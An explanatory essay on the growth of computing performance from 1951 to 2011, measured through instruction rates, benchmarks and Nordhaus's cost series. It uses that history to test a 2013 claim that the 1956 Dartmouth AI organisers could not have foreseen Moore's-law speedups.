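# The growth of computing performance from the 1950s to 2011, and whether it could have been foreseen in 1956

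## Computers in 1956 and in 2011, and the claim about what could be foreseen

Computing performance is the amount of calculation a machine completes in a given time. A leading processor completed a few thousand instructions per second in the early 1950s and more than a hundred billion in 2011. Whether a 1956 prediction about computers seems foolish or sensible today depends partly on how much faster forecasters could then have expected computers to become.

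### From vacuum tubes to microprocessors

An instruction is a basic command to a processor, the part of a computer that does the calculating. It might be to add two numbers, copy a number out of memory, or jump to another point in the program if the last result was negative. A program is a list of instructions, stored in memory as numbers. On the IBM 704, a large scientific computer of the mid-1950s, each instruction filled one "word" of 36 binary digits (bits). According to *IBM 704* (1961), by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL), the first twelve bits usually specified the operation, and the last fifteen gave an address, the location in memory of the number the processor needed. Fifteen bits can represent 2^15, or 32,768, addresses, and the largest memory a customer could order had that many locations. The machine had 91 different instructions.

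A processor is made of many switches that turn one another on and off, and much of the history of computer hardware is about what people made those switches from. The first electronic machines used vacuum tubes, airless glass bulbs in which a heated element gives off electrons and a small voltage controls whether they flow. ENIAC, the pioneering electronic computer of 1946, had 18,000 of them, according to SchoolNet. Tubes ran hot, took up room and burned out.

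A transistor does the same switching inside a small solid piece of semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain invented it at Bell Labs in 1947 (Computer History Museum, 2016), and the economist William Nordhaus dates its introduction into computers to 1953 to 1956 (*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, 2007). So by 1956 the changeover had barely begun. *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (Weik, 1955) lists two IBM calculators that give an idea of the potential gain. The 607 had 2,584 tubes, drew 13.5 kilovolt-amperes of power and took 520 microseconds (millionths of a second) per addition. The 608, which used transistors, drew 2.3 kilovolt-amperes and took 220 microseconds. IBM had made only one 608 by then, an engineering model, but BRL already saw "a definite trend toward transistorization" in its survey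 work of the mid-1950s. IBM's large scientific computers used tubes until the 7090, which IBM developed at the end of the decade.

Early transistors were separate parts that had to be wired together. An integrated circuit eliminates most of that wiring because its maker forms the transistors, the other components and their connections together on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby invented one at Texas Instruments in 1958, so nobody in 1956 had seen one. The Computer History Museum (2017) credits staff at Fairchild Semiconductor with the monolithic integrated circuit, in which the whole circuit is in a single crystal, and with the planar process for manufacturing it. The museum regards both as foundations of every significant computer chip since. Computers switched to integrated circuits in the 1960s and 1970s.

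Once enough transistors could fit on one chip, a whole processor could too. Such a chip is called a microprocessor, and the first was Intel's 4004 of 1971. It had around 2,300 transistors and executed about 92,000 instructions per second (De Maesschalck, 2011).

### An IBM 704 and a Core i7

IBM introduced the 704 in 1954, and it was the company's best scientific machine for much of the decade. According to Columbia University's *The IBM 704*, it was the first mass-produced computer with floating-point arithmetic and core memory. Floating-point arithmetic stores a number as a fraction and an exponent, so very large and very small values fit in the same space. Core memory was a mesh of tiny magnetic rings, each storing one bit.

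In December 1955, by Weik's count, one 704 existed and 35 were on order, and a new customer could expect to wait about 18 months. The machine took up 3,000 square feet with ten tape units, plus 400 more for IBM's maintenance engineers, and needed roughly 40 tons of air conditioning (a ton here is a unit of cooling). Its weight is given as anywhere from 19,466 pounds to over 30,000, depending on which cabinets are counted. The basic system rented for $30,550 a month. The purchase price was about $2 million, and 123 customers rented or bought a 704, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 704 Electronic Data Processing System*.

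For this they got 8,192 words of core memory in the 1955 configuration. That is about 37 kilobytes, enough for some 49,000 characters of text, or perhaps 25 pages of a book. The maximum was 32,768 words, or about 147 kilobytes, but one laboratory whose first 704 arrived in 1956 began with 4,096 words, according to computer-history.info's *The IBM 704 and 709 Systems*.

Institutions used these computers, and nobody had one at home. According to BRL's 1961 list, the army used them to compute missile trajectories, the Strategic Air Command to select targets, General Motors to design engines, and the Tennessee Valley Authority to work out every hour which power stations to run. A programmer at such a place might get some time for a more unusual project, as when Alex Bernstein used a 704 for a chess program in 1958.

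Intel released the Core i7-3960X on 14 November 2011. The chip measures 20.8 by 20.9 millimetres, about the size of a postage stamp, and holds 2.27 billion transistors, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Releases Core i7 "Sandy Bridge-E" Processors* (2011). The 701, the tube machine that came before the 704, had 4,000 tubes. The Intel chip's transistors form six cores, which are processors that work side by side, and up to 15 megabytes of fast memory. That memory alone is about a hundred times the largest core memory of a 704, and the computer also has main memory on separate modules.

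The Core i7-3960X was a luxury product for 2011. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Core i7-3960X Review* (2011) compared it with ordinary four-core chips of the same family, which had 995 million transistors. But it was sold to individuals, at a price of $990, and Williams (2011), in *Intel Core i7-3960X Extreme Edition Review*, addressed people who wanted to build "the biggest, baddest high-end PC around".

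Comparing $990 with $2 million slightly overstates the fall in price, because the $2 million bought a whole installation with tape drives and a printer, while the $990 bought a chip without a circuit board, memory or cooler. BRL's price list allows a fairer comparison, since it lists the 704's central processing unit separately at $523,800 and the largest core memory at $1,040,000. The price of the processor alone fell by a factor of about 530, and correcting for inflation would make the fall larger.

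### Doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The handiest way to express the pace is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double:

doubling time = years elapsed ÷ log₂(growth factor)

The base-2 logarithm of a growth factor is the number of doublings. Suppose the best machine completes 1,000 instructions per second in one year and 8,000 six years later. The growth factor is 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, so speed doubled three times in six years. The doubling time is therefore two years.

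Two observations alone cannot show that growth is exponential, because a straight line also fits them. On that line, speed gains 7,000 instructions per second every six years. The two projections hardly differ for a while, but after sixty years the straight line reaches 71,000 instructions per second and the exponential curve exceeds a trillion.

Someone in 1956 who correctly expected exponential growth, but misjudged the doubling time by a year, could still have been wrong about 2011 by a factor of several hundred. Over those 55 years, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by about 190 million, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about 330,000.

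### The claim of 2013

In the summer of 1956 a small group met at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, for the research project that gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. The organisers, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten well-chosen people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in two months.

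In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) considered how reasonable this was given what the organisers knew, and were fairly lenient. They pointed out that the computers of the time were far simpler than a brain. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who thought artificial intelligence feasible on such equipment was therefore assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong et al. considered this assumption neither obviously wrong nor obviously right.

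A commenter in the online discussion that followed thought this was far too mild. The commenter put the IBM 704 at 4,000 instructions per second and a top Intel chip of 2011 at 177 billion, a figure that fits the Core i7-3960X. The commenter compared these with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1997 estimate that simulating human behaviour would take 100 trillion instructions per second. By those numbers, the 704 was 25 billion times too slow, and even the 2011 chip was more than 500 times too slow. The commenter added that there was "no reason in 1956 to anticipate the high speed of Moore's Law".

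The argument depends on that last remark. Without it, the organisers could easily reply that their machines were too slow and that they were counting on better ones. In the commenter's view, if they had no grounds for counting on better machines, they must have believed that the brain wastes all but a tiny fraction of its capacity.

The claim about foresight packs several things together, and they can be true or false separately. It has four premises:

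1. **The growth was a factor of tens of millions.** Dividing 177 billion by 4,000 gives about 44 million, or a little over 25 doublings. The result depends on both speeds, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *IBM 704* puts the older machine at about 40,000 instructions per second, ten times the commenter's figure.
2. **That growth was Moore's law.** Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on an integrated circuit was doubling at a regular interval. His observation counts components, and the commenter's figures count instructions per second, so the premise needs some link between the two.
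3. **Artificial intelligence needed it.** Here the commenter relied on Moravec. If a program could have matched human abilities on a far smaller machine, a failure to foresee faster hardware would have done the Dartmouth forecast little harm. Another participant in the discussion objected that an estimate from 1997, with decades of neuroscience behind it, is a poor guide to what anyone in the 1950s thought a brain could do.
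4. **Nothing known in 1956 supported expecting it.** This premise concerns evidence, and what people actually believed is a different matter. A lucky guess from 1956 would not refute it. A run of measurements that pointed the right way would, even if nobody at the time had bothered to plot them.

Hindsight is more likely to bias judgments of the fourth premise than of the others. Armstrong and his co-authors warned that people easily convince themselves that past events were inevitable, and even remember their own predictions as better than they were. Their remedy was to rely on what forecasters wrote at the time, not on what they said about it afterwards.

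Even with the documents in hand, "anticipate" can mean very different things. An engineer who wrote in 1956 that future computers would be faster was anticipating something, but a salesman would have said the same. A stronger prediction gives a factor, for instance that a machine now on the drawing board will run a hundred times as fast as the 704. That number can turn out wrong, but the prediction covers a single step and leaves open what happens next. On the commenter's figures, computers would still have become about 440,000 times faster after that step. A prediction of a sustained rate, such as a doubling every two years for decades, is stronger still, because a rate compounds and so gives a figure for any later date.

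The commenter's claim about "the high speed of Moore's Law" concerns a rate of growth, so it would not be refuted by letters and reports in which engineers of the 1950s expected faster machines, or promised one a hundred times faster. The accusation against the Dartmouth organisers is easier to refute. To defend themselves, they needed only good reason to expect a single large enough increase in speed within the time they had in mind, not a law of growth.

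## What instructions per second measures

The factor of 44 million in the 2013 claim is only as good as the two instruction rates behind it. On paper each of them is a simple product:

instructions per second = clock rate × instructions per cycle × number of cores

The clock rate is the number of timing cycles a processor goes through each second. Instructions per cycle is the average number of instructions one core completes in a cycle. People usually express instructions per second in millions, or MIPS.

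IBM's manual for the 704, *704 electronic data-processing machine* (1955), gives the length of a cycle as 12 microseconds, or about 83,000 cycles per second. An ordinary addition took two cycles, so a program of only additions completed half an instruction per cycle, or about 41,700 per second.

The Core i7-3960X has six cores running at 3.3 billion cycles per second, and its published rating is 176 billion instructions per second (the 2013 commenter had 177 billion). By the same calculation, each core would have to complete nearly nine instructions per cycle, but a core of that generation could complete four or five at best. The chip did not really complete 176 billion instructions per second. Its rating is that high because the meaning of "MIPS" changed between the two machines.

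### Why instructions are not equal units

Intel's 4004 microprocessor completed more than twice as many instructions per second as the 704, a vacuum-tube computer from 1954. But the 4004 worked on four bits at a time, while the 704 worked on 36. To add two 36-bit numbers, the 4004 needed at least nine additions, plus other instructions to move the pieces in and out. The 704 needed only one addition, so it did the job several times faster.

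Instructions also differ in how much they do. The 704's Transfer on Index instruction compares a counter with a number and, if the counter is larger, subtracts the number from it and jumps to another part of the program. A designer who prefers simple instructions would split this into two or three. Nordhaus puts complex instruction sets at 200 to 400 instructions and reduced ones at 30 to 50. A machine with a reduced set must execute more instructions to do the same work, so it can have a higher MIPS figure than a machine with a complex set and still take longer to finish.

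A program can speed up by executing fewer instructions. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) describes a chess program that often counts how many bits in a word are ones. Normally it calls a subroutine to do this. When the compiler (the software that translates source code into machine instructions) used a single bit-counting instruction instead, the run time fell from 47 seconds to 44. An instruction rate measures that gain poorly, because the faster version executes fewer instructions.

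The number of instructions a computer executes per second also depends on how long the processor waits for memory. The 704's core memory delivered a word in exactly one cycle, so it kept up with the processor. By 2011 processors had become so much faster than main memory that a single fetch could take a couple of hundred cycles. Designers put small, fast memories called caches on the chip to avoid most of these fetches, but a program with too much data for the cache still runs far more slowly than one whose data fits.

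Jump instructions, or branches, also cause delays. A modern processor starts later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, so it has to predict the outcome of each branch, and each wrong prediction wastes work. In one run of the chess program, the processor mispredicted 2.6 billion of 56 billion branches, nearly one in twenty.

A manufacturer can avoid all of this by quoting a peak rate, the speed on an artificial sequence with few branches and all its data immediately available. The National Research Council, in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), called this "a computer's speed when it is doing nothing". The sustained rate on real programs is lower and varies from one program to another.

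### The Gibson mix and the true speed of the 704

If the rate depends on the program, one remedy is to agree on a typical program. In 1959 Jack Gibson of IBM worked out how often scientific programs used each type of instruction. His figures came mainly from seven programs run on the IBM 704, with a small contribution from the smaller IBM 650. He sorted the instructions into twelve classes and added a thirteenth for indexing, which adjusts the address in an instruction by a number held in a special register.

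To rate a computer with the Gibson mix, one multiplies the time for each class of instruction by its share of the mix and adds up the products. The sum is the average time per instruction, and dividing one second by it gives the rate. Averaging the rates instead would overstate the speed. The 704 could do 41,700 additions or 4,170 multiplications per second, and the average of those rates is about 23,000. But a program that alternated between the two would have managed only 7,600 instructions per second, because it would have spent nearly all its time multiplying.

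Nordhaus thinks weighted mixes of this kind, with frequencies taken from computer centres' records, were probably the closest anyone came to an ideal measure of computing power. Some of Gibson's proportions have held up surprisingly well. If indexing is excluded, loads and stores (moving numbers between memory and processor) made up 38 percent of his instructions and branches 20 percent. In the chess program of 2026, the shares are 37 and 11 percent.

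No machine suits the Gibson mix better than the 704, since most of the weights came from it. The manual lists the number of cycles for every instruction:

| Class of instruction | Gibson's weight (%) | Cycles on the 704 | Weight × cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads and stores | 31.2 | 2 | 62.4 |
| Fixed-point addition and subtraction | 6.1 | 2 | 12.2 |
| Comparisons | 3.8 | 3 | 11.4 |
| Branches | 16.6 | 2 | 33.2 |
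| Floating-point addition and subtraction | 6.9 | 7 | 48.3 |
| Floating-point multiplication | 3.8 | 17 | 64.6 |
| Floating-point division | 1.5 | 18 | 27.0 |
| Fixed-point multiplication | 0.6 | 20 | 12.0 |
| Fixed-point division | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Shifts | 4.4 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Logical operations | 1.6 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Instructions not using registers | 5.3 | 2 | 10.6 |
| Total without indexing | 82.0 | | 297.7 |

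(Fixed-point arithmetic is arithmetic without a stored exponent. Long shifts and some logical operations took a cycle or more extra, but this hardly affects the total.)

Dividing 297.7 by 82 gives 3.63 cycles, or 43.6 microseconds, per instruction, so the 704 completed about 23,000 instructions per second on Gibson's scientific programs. This figure leaves out indexing, which is the most literal way to count, because the 704 did indexing as part of other instructions and the manual adds no time for it. Counting indexing as an extra operation that takes no time gives 28,000.

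IBM promised a higher rate of "about 40,000 per second on most problems". This is right for programs that do no floating-point arithmetic and never multiply or divide. Without those instructions, the mix averages 2.06 cycles per instruction, and the rate rises to about 40,500 instructions per second. Floating-point instructions made up only 15 percent of Gibson's scientific programs but took 47 percent of the time. A chess program has little use for them, so it would presumably have run near IBM's figure.

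Some lists give the 704's speed as 12,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). That figure is for additions, which took seven cycles each, and it is consistent with either instruction rate.

The commenter's figure of 4,000 instructions per second is harder to justify. At that rate, the average instruction would have taken 250 microseconds. Fixed-point multiplication and division, the slowest arithmetic on the machine, took 240, so even a program of only multiplications would have run slightly faster. Perhaps someone mistook the multiplication rate for a general one, or dropped a zero from 40,000. A real program could have averaged 4,000 if it spent most of its time waiting for magnetic tape, which supplied 2,500 words per second, but the figure would then measure the speed of the tape drive.

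The 704 ran at 23,000 instructions per second on scientific work and about 40,000 on simpler work, roughly six to ten times the commenter's figure. If the Intel chip's rating is correct, the factor falls from 44 million to between 4.4 million and 7.7 million.

### Knight's and Moravec's formulas

A mix of instruction times still leaves out the length of the words and the size of the memory. Kenneth Knight of RAND, an American research institute, included both in an index he published in 1966. Nordhaus gives it in a short form:

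Knight's index = 10⁶ × (word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)

Word length is in bits. Subtracting seven gives extra weight to long words. A 36-bit word counts as 29 and a 16-bit word as 9, so the longer word counts more than three times as much. Memory is the machine's storage capacity. Calculation time is the time the processor needs for a given amount of work. Input-output time is the time spent reading data in and sending results out, including waiting for tape, which an instruction rate does not include. The factor of a million only sets the scale.

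Knight tested how well different machines handled different applications and fitted the parameters of his formula to their actual performance. The short form omits those details and should not be taken literally. Under it, expanding a 704's memory from 4,096 to 32,768 words would multiply its score by eight, even though its instructions would run no faster.

Hans Moravec, whose estimate for simulating human behaviour the commenter used, proposed a measure with a clearer rationale. He defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second:

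Moravec's power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The top line estimates the information in one operation, in bits. Most of the constant 6 is the five bits needed to pick one of the 32 possible instructions Moravec assumed. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick a location in memory, which is 15 for a memory of 32,768 words. The last term, half the length of a word, is for the data. The bottom line is the average time per operation for a program with seven additions for every multiplication.

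For a 704 with the largest memory, counted in words, the numerator is 6 + 15 + 18, or 39 bits. The average operation takes 51 microseconds, giving a power of about 765,000 bits per second. With the smallest memory it is about 706,000. An eightfold difference in memory therefore changes the result by 8 percent. For any program that fits in the smaller memory, this seems more sensible than Knight's factor of eight. At 51 microseconds each, the 704 did 19,600 operations per second, which is close to the 23,000 from the Gibson calculation, although Moravec's mix contains only two kinds of operation.

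Nordhaus likes the formula because historians know or can estimate its few inputs for almost any computer since 1940. But it leaves out many of the operations modern computers perform and all the benefits of better software.

### The VAX, Dhrystone and the Core i7

Both formulas need only a machine's specifications. The alternative is to run a program and time it, and this changed the meaning of MIPS.

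In 1977 the Digital Equipment Corporation brought out the VAX-11/780, a mid-sized computer. The company marketed it as equivalent to a machine that executed a million IBM System/370 instructions per second. The industry adopted it as the standard computer for one MIPS (million instructions per second), so a rating of 10 MIPS often meant "ten times as fast as a VAX", whatever the rated machine's own instructions were like. The VAX executed only about half a million of its own instructions per second. It ran at five million cycles per second, and engineers later measured an average of more than ten cycles per instruction.

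Dhrystone, a test program from 1984, made this into a formal unit. It is a short loop of whole-number arithmetic and text handling. The VAX ran the loop 1,757 times per second, so a machine scores 1 MIPS for every 1,757 loops it completes per second.

This explains the figure of nine instructions per cycle. The Core i7-3960X's rating is a Dhrystone score, equal to about 310 million loops per second across the six cores. The 2013 commenter divided a speed in VAX equivalents by a speed in IBM 704 instructions.

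In a leaflet for the fortieth anniversary of the 4004, Intel gave a figure only about half as large, 92 billion instructions per second for "today's" Core i7. But Core i7 is a family of chips, and a four-core member, the 875K, has a published rating of 92.1 billion. The 3960X has 1.5 times as many cores, a clock about 13 percent faster and, by these ratings, about 13 percent more output per cycle in each core. Multiplied together, these differences give a factor of 1.9, which accounts for the entire gap.

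The two figures are compatible but hardly independent evidence, because Intel listed Wikipedia among its data sources and the commenter under *AI prediction case study 1* also took the 177 billion from Wikipedia.

### SPEC

Dhrystone is so small that it fits in the cache, so it doesn't measure memory delays, and a good compiler can remove some of the work it is supposed to measure. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) therefore times real programs. The 2000 edition of its benchmark suite had 12 programs that mostly used whole numbers, including a chess program and a compiler, and 14 that mostly used floating-point arithmetic, such as simulations of car crashes and the spread of pollution. The score compares the running times with those of a reference machine, so the number of instructions doesn't matter.

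This is a much better test, but the National Research Council still considered its results rough approximations of absolute performance, and pointed out that manufacturers often tune their computers to the benchmark before publishing a score. Nordhaus objected that most benchmarks give every program equal weight, even though home users probably don't run programs like SPEC's quantum chromodynamics test.

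Benchmarks for ordinary office work do not always agree either. Nordhaus and Eric Weese compared two of them, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, on the same 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999. The two benchmarks ranked the machines very similarly, but over the 11 months covered, performance per dollar improved at 38 percent a year on SYSmark98 and 24 percent on WorldBench. Even with identical machines and programs, results differed by as much as 17 percent. Nordhaus and Weese asked the publishers why and got no explanation.

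### How far off the measure can be

Nordhaus had to join several of these measures to cover a century and a half, from addition times for the oldest machines to benchmark scores for the newest. He set manual arithmetic at 1, roughly the score of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Small errors at each join could have accumulated into a large one, so he tested a recent machine directly.

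Ray Fair ran a small program on a Dell personal computer with a 1.7-gigahertz processor. It did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. With these times, Moravec's formula rated the Dell 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as manual calculation. The chained index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹, about 13 percent lower.

That is impressively close for a chain of this length, and good evidence that the joins did not introduce a large drift. It is weaker evidence that the index measures speed. Judged only by the time taken to do seven additions for each multiplication, the Dell was about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ times as fast as a person. The remaining factor of ten presumably comes from the numerator of Moravec's formula, which gives a computer a higher score for longer words and a larger memory. A measure of calculating speed alone would leave that factor out.

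The ratio between the speeds of the Core i7-3960X and the 704 depends on choices with similarly large effects. The highest defensible ratio, 7.7 million, uses the chip's full rating and the 704's speed on scientific programs. But a program that cannot be divided among cores uses only one of the six, which runs about 29 billion VAX-style instructions per second. That is about 730,000 times the 704's speed of 40,000 on simple work. Counting the chip's own instructions instead would at least halve this ratio, although many of those instructions do more than a 704 instruction did.

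Estimates of how much faster the newer machine is could therefore differ by a factor of ten or twenty. A difference that large would make a comparison between two computers of the same decade useless, but over the 57 years between these two it amounts to three or four doublings out of roughly twenty, or six to nine years of progress if speed doubles every two years.

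## How much computing performance grew from 1951 to 2011

The first premise of the 2013 claim is that computers became tens of millions of times faster. Published instruction rates for eight well-known machines give a rough idea of the growth:

| Machine | Year | Type | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | Vacuum-tube computer | 0.002 |
| IBM 7030 "Stretch" | 1961 | Supercomputer with transistors | 1.2 |
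| CDC 6600 | 1965 | Supercomputer with transistors | 10 |
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | First microprocessor | 0.092 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1977 | Mid-sized computer | 1 |
| Intel Pentium | 1994 | Chip for personal computers | 188 |
| Intel Pentium 4 Extreme Edition | 2003 | Chip for personal computers | 9,726 |
| Intel Core i7-3960X | 2011 | Six-core chip for personal computers | 176,170 |

The Core i7's rating is 88 million times that of UNIVAC I. That is 26.4 doublings in 60 years, or one every 2.27 years. The later ratings are in VAX equivalents, so the ratio is approximate.

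The growth looks very uneven. Speed doubled about every 14 months from UNIVAC I to the CDC 6600, but only every seven years from the CDC 6600 to the Pentium. Most of that slow stretch comes from the choice of machines. The early entries are among the largest computers of their day, and the later ones are single chips for personal computers. The Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer, was rated at 160 MIPS, nearly matching the Pentium 19 years before it came out. Microprocessors improved more steadily. Their ratings rose by a factor of 1.9 million in the 40 years from the 4004 to the Core i7, doubling every 1.9 years.

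The 2013 commenter started from the IBM 704 of 1954. Estimates of its speed differ by a factor of ten, and each gives a different growth factor to 2011:

| Assumed speed of the 704 (instructions per second) | Growth factor | Doublings | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (the commenter's figure) | 44 million | 25.4 | 2.2 |
| 23,000 (scientific programs) | 7.7 million | 22.9 | 2.5 |
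| 40,000 (simpler programs) | 4.4 million | 22.1 | 2.6 |

A tenfold difference in the starting speed changes the doubling time by only four months. Counting only one of the Core i7's six cores adds about another four months, for a doubling time of 2.9 years. "Tens of millions" is right if growth is measured from UNIVAC I and too high if it is measured from the 704, but either way speed doubled every two to three years for more than half a century.

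### Speed and price

These ratios ignore cost. Price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, includes it. Between the 704 and the Core i7, the price of the processor alone fell by a factor of about 530. If the 704 ran at 40,000 instructions per second, the speed a dollar could buy rose by a factor of 2.3 billion. That is 31 doublings, or one every 1.8 years. US consumer prices rose about eightfold in the same period, and adjusting for this adds three doublings and shortens the doubling time to 1.7 years.

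Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, quote an example from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. At MIT in 1967, Kurzweil used a computer that ran at 0.25 MIPS and cost several million dollars. By the early 2000s he had bought one that ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. The newer computer was 4,000 times as fast, and the price had fallen by a factor of well over a thousand, so the lower price contributed almost as much to the gain in performance per dollar as the higher speed did.

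Computers that still cost millions of dollars were far more powerful than desktops. In June 1993 the world's top supercomputer performed 59.7 billion floating-point operations per second. By November 2006 IBM's Blue Gene/L, with 131,072 processors, had raised the record to 280,600 billion, a doubling every 1.1 years. Nordhaus rated Blue Gene/L at about 53,000 times the power of the best personal computer on his list. By his conversion factors, it delivered roughly 890 million MIPS, or 440 billion times the performance of UNIVAC I, which implies a doubling every 1.4 years since 1951. The conversion is rough, and Nordhaus suspected that the builders of such machines tuned them to the benchmark. Even so, "tens of millions" is far too low for a comparison between the largest machines of each period.

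Supercomputers were poor value, though. Nordhaus calculated that a 2002 IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a 2004 Dell personal computer.

### The cost of computing from 1850 to 2006

The result of comparing two machines depends heavily on which two are chosen. Nordhaus avoided this problem by collecting prices and performance figures for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. For machines built between 1945 and 1961 he relied mainly on the US Army's surveys, and for later ones on Knight's work and John McCallum's list.

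The oldest devices were the hardest to rate. Nordhaus and Eric Weese found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with one of its adding machines could add a column of figures six times as fast as without it. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion finished the addition problems in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. Nordhaus did not treat the champion as typical, and estimated from the requirements for Japanese abacus licences that a user at the lowest grade was only about 10 percent faster than someone working by hand.

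Nordhaus estimated the cost of a calculation by treating each machine as a piece of capital. He assumed a real interest rate of 10 percent a year, depreciation of another 10 percent, and 2,000 hours of use a year. A computer priced at $1 million therefore cost $200,000 a year, or $100 an hour, before operating costs. He added estimates of operating costs, corrected for inflation, and divided by the machine's computing power. The assumptions are crude, but an error of 20 percent hardly matters when the cost of a calculation changes by a factor of trillions.

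From manual arithmetic in 1850 to the computers of 2006, computing power rose by a factor of about 2 trillion and the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. Relative to wages, the cost fell by a factor of 73 trillion. Almost all of this happened after 1945. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person calculating by hand.

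Nordhaus expresses growth as a logarithmic rate, the natural logarithm of the growth factor divided by the number of years. A quantity that doubles every year has a logarithmic rate of 0.693, or 69.3 percent, so dividing 69.3 by the rate in percent gives the doubling time. For a falling cost, the same division gives the halving time. To find the rate in each period, he plotted the logarithm of cost against time and fitted a chain of straight lines that could bend in 1945 and every ten years after that:

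| Period | Fall in the cost of computing (logarithmic, % a year) | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | More than 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.1 |

Only the changes of trend in 1945 and 1985 are clear. Those in 1955 and 1965 are smaller than their margins of error, so the cost of computing may well have fallen at a constant rate for the first thirty years after the war. The slowdown after 1975 is of borderline statistical significance. Nordhaus places it in the 1970s, although in his regression the slow decade runs from 1975 to 1985, and he leaves its cause open.

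Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the computing power of the median machine in his sample grew by only 7.9 percent a year, and its memory halved. Presumably small personal computers were replacing larger machines in the sample. That would explain why the typical computer's power grew so slowly, but not why the cost of a calculation fell more slowly than before, because that cost already allows for the lower price of small machines.

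Two of the medians contain misprints. The cost of a million units of computing power in the 1950s is printed as $76.40 but must be $0.764, with a minus sign missing from the exponent. The medians for the 1940s and 1960s are $25.70 and about 3 cents, so the printed figure would mean that computing became three times as expensive in the decade when transistors arrived. Nordhaus's own growth rates show the cost falling by 38.9 percent a year between the 1940s and the 1950s. Over the same interval, computing power rose from 1,670 to 118,000 units at 47.2 percent a year, which takes nine years. Nine years at 38.9 percent reduce the cost by a factor of 33, from $25.70 to about 77 cents. A similar check shows that the labour cost of computing in the 1980s should be a tenth of the printed figure.

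The cost of computing falls much faster in Nordhaus's estimates than computer prices do in official indexes. US government indexes show real declines of 18 to 31 percent a year over various periods between 1969 and 2004, while his estimates for similar periods are 51 and 58 percent. One reason is that people buy computers for more than computation. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the Pentium 4 processor accounted for $218. The rest paid for things like the disk drive, case and software, which probably did not get cheaper as quickly. Official indexes are meant to value the whole package, but Nordhaus divides its price by its computing power alone. The official index for semiconductors, which excludes most of the package, fell by 50.5 percent a year from 1990 to 2004.

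His index may still somewhat overstate growth in recent decades. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose by 52 percent a year on the WorldBench office test and by 62 percent on his own measure. The doubling times are 1.3 and 1.1 years, so the choice of test makes little difference to the finding that progress was very rapid after 1985.

### When fast growth began

Nordhaus dates the start of fast growth to 1944. He used a Chow test, which checks whether the data before and after a given year follow the same trend, and 1944 divided the data best. Neighbouring years did almost as well, so the start is better dated to the mid-1940s. Estimates for the earliest machines differ by as much as a factor of three, or 1.6 doublings, which is small compared with the 6.5 halvings in the cost of computing in the ten years after 1945.

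The computer scientist Jim Gray (1999), in his Turing Award lecture *What Next?*, put the change more than a decade later. He multiplied operations per second by the bits in each operation and divided by the system's price over three years. The result doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. On this account the acceleration came between 1955 and 1960, with the transistor.

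By the time of the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, computing performance had been growing fast for a decade if Nordhaus is right, but that fast growth had barely started if Gray is right.

But Nordhaus's and Gray's series are nearly consistent on how fast the machines improved. At Nordhaus's rates, the cost of computing went through about half a halving in the 55 years from 1890 to 1945, 6.5 halvings in the next ten years, and three from 1955 to 1960. That makes ten halvings in 70 years, or one every seven years, which matches Gray's figure. Gray grouped machines by technology, with everything before the transistor in one group. His seven-year figure therefore averages a period when mechanical calculators barely improved with one when electronic computers improved very quickly.

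The speeds of the vacuum-tube machines support Nordhaus's date. UNIVAC I completed about 2,000 instructions per second in 1951, and the 704 completed at least 23,000 on scientific programs in 1954. The machines had different purposes, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress, but a more than tenfold gain in three years is hard to reconcile with a doubling every seven years.

A third possibility is that there was no sudden break. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six series on data storage, data transmission and calculation, most of which go back to the nineteenth century. They used only record-setting technologies and fitted this formula to each series:

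performance = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here *t* is time, α and β set the level and pace of growth, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. With a λ of −0.1, for example, it would shrink by about seven years per century. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth.

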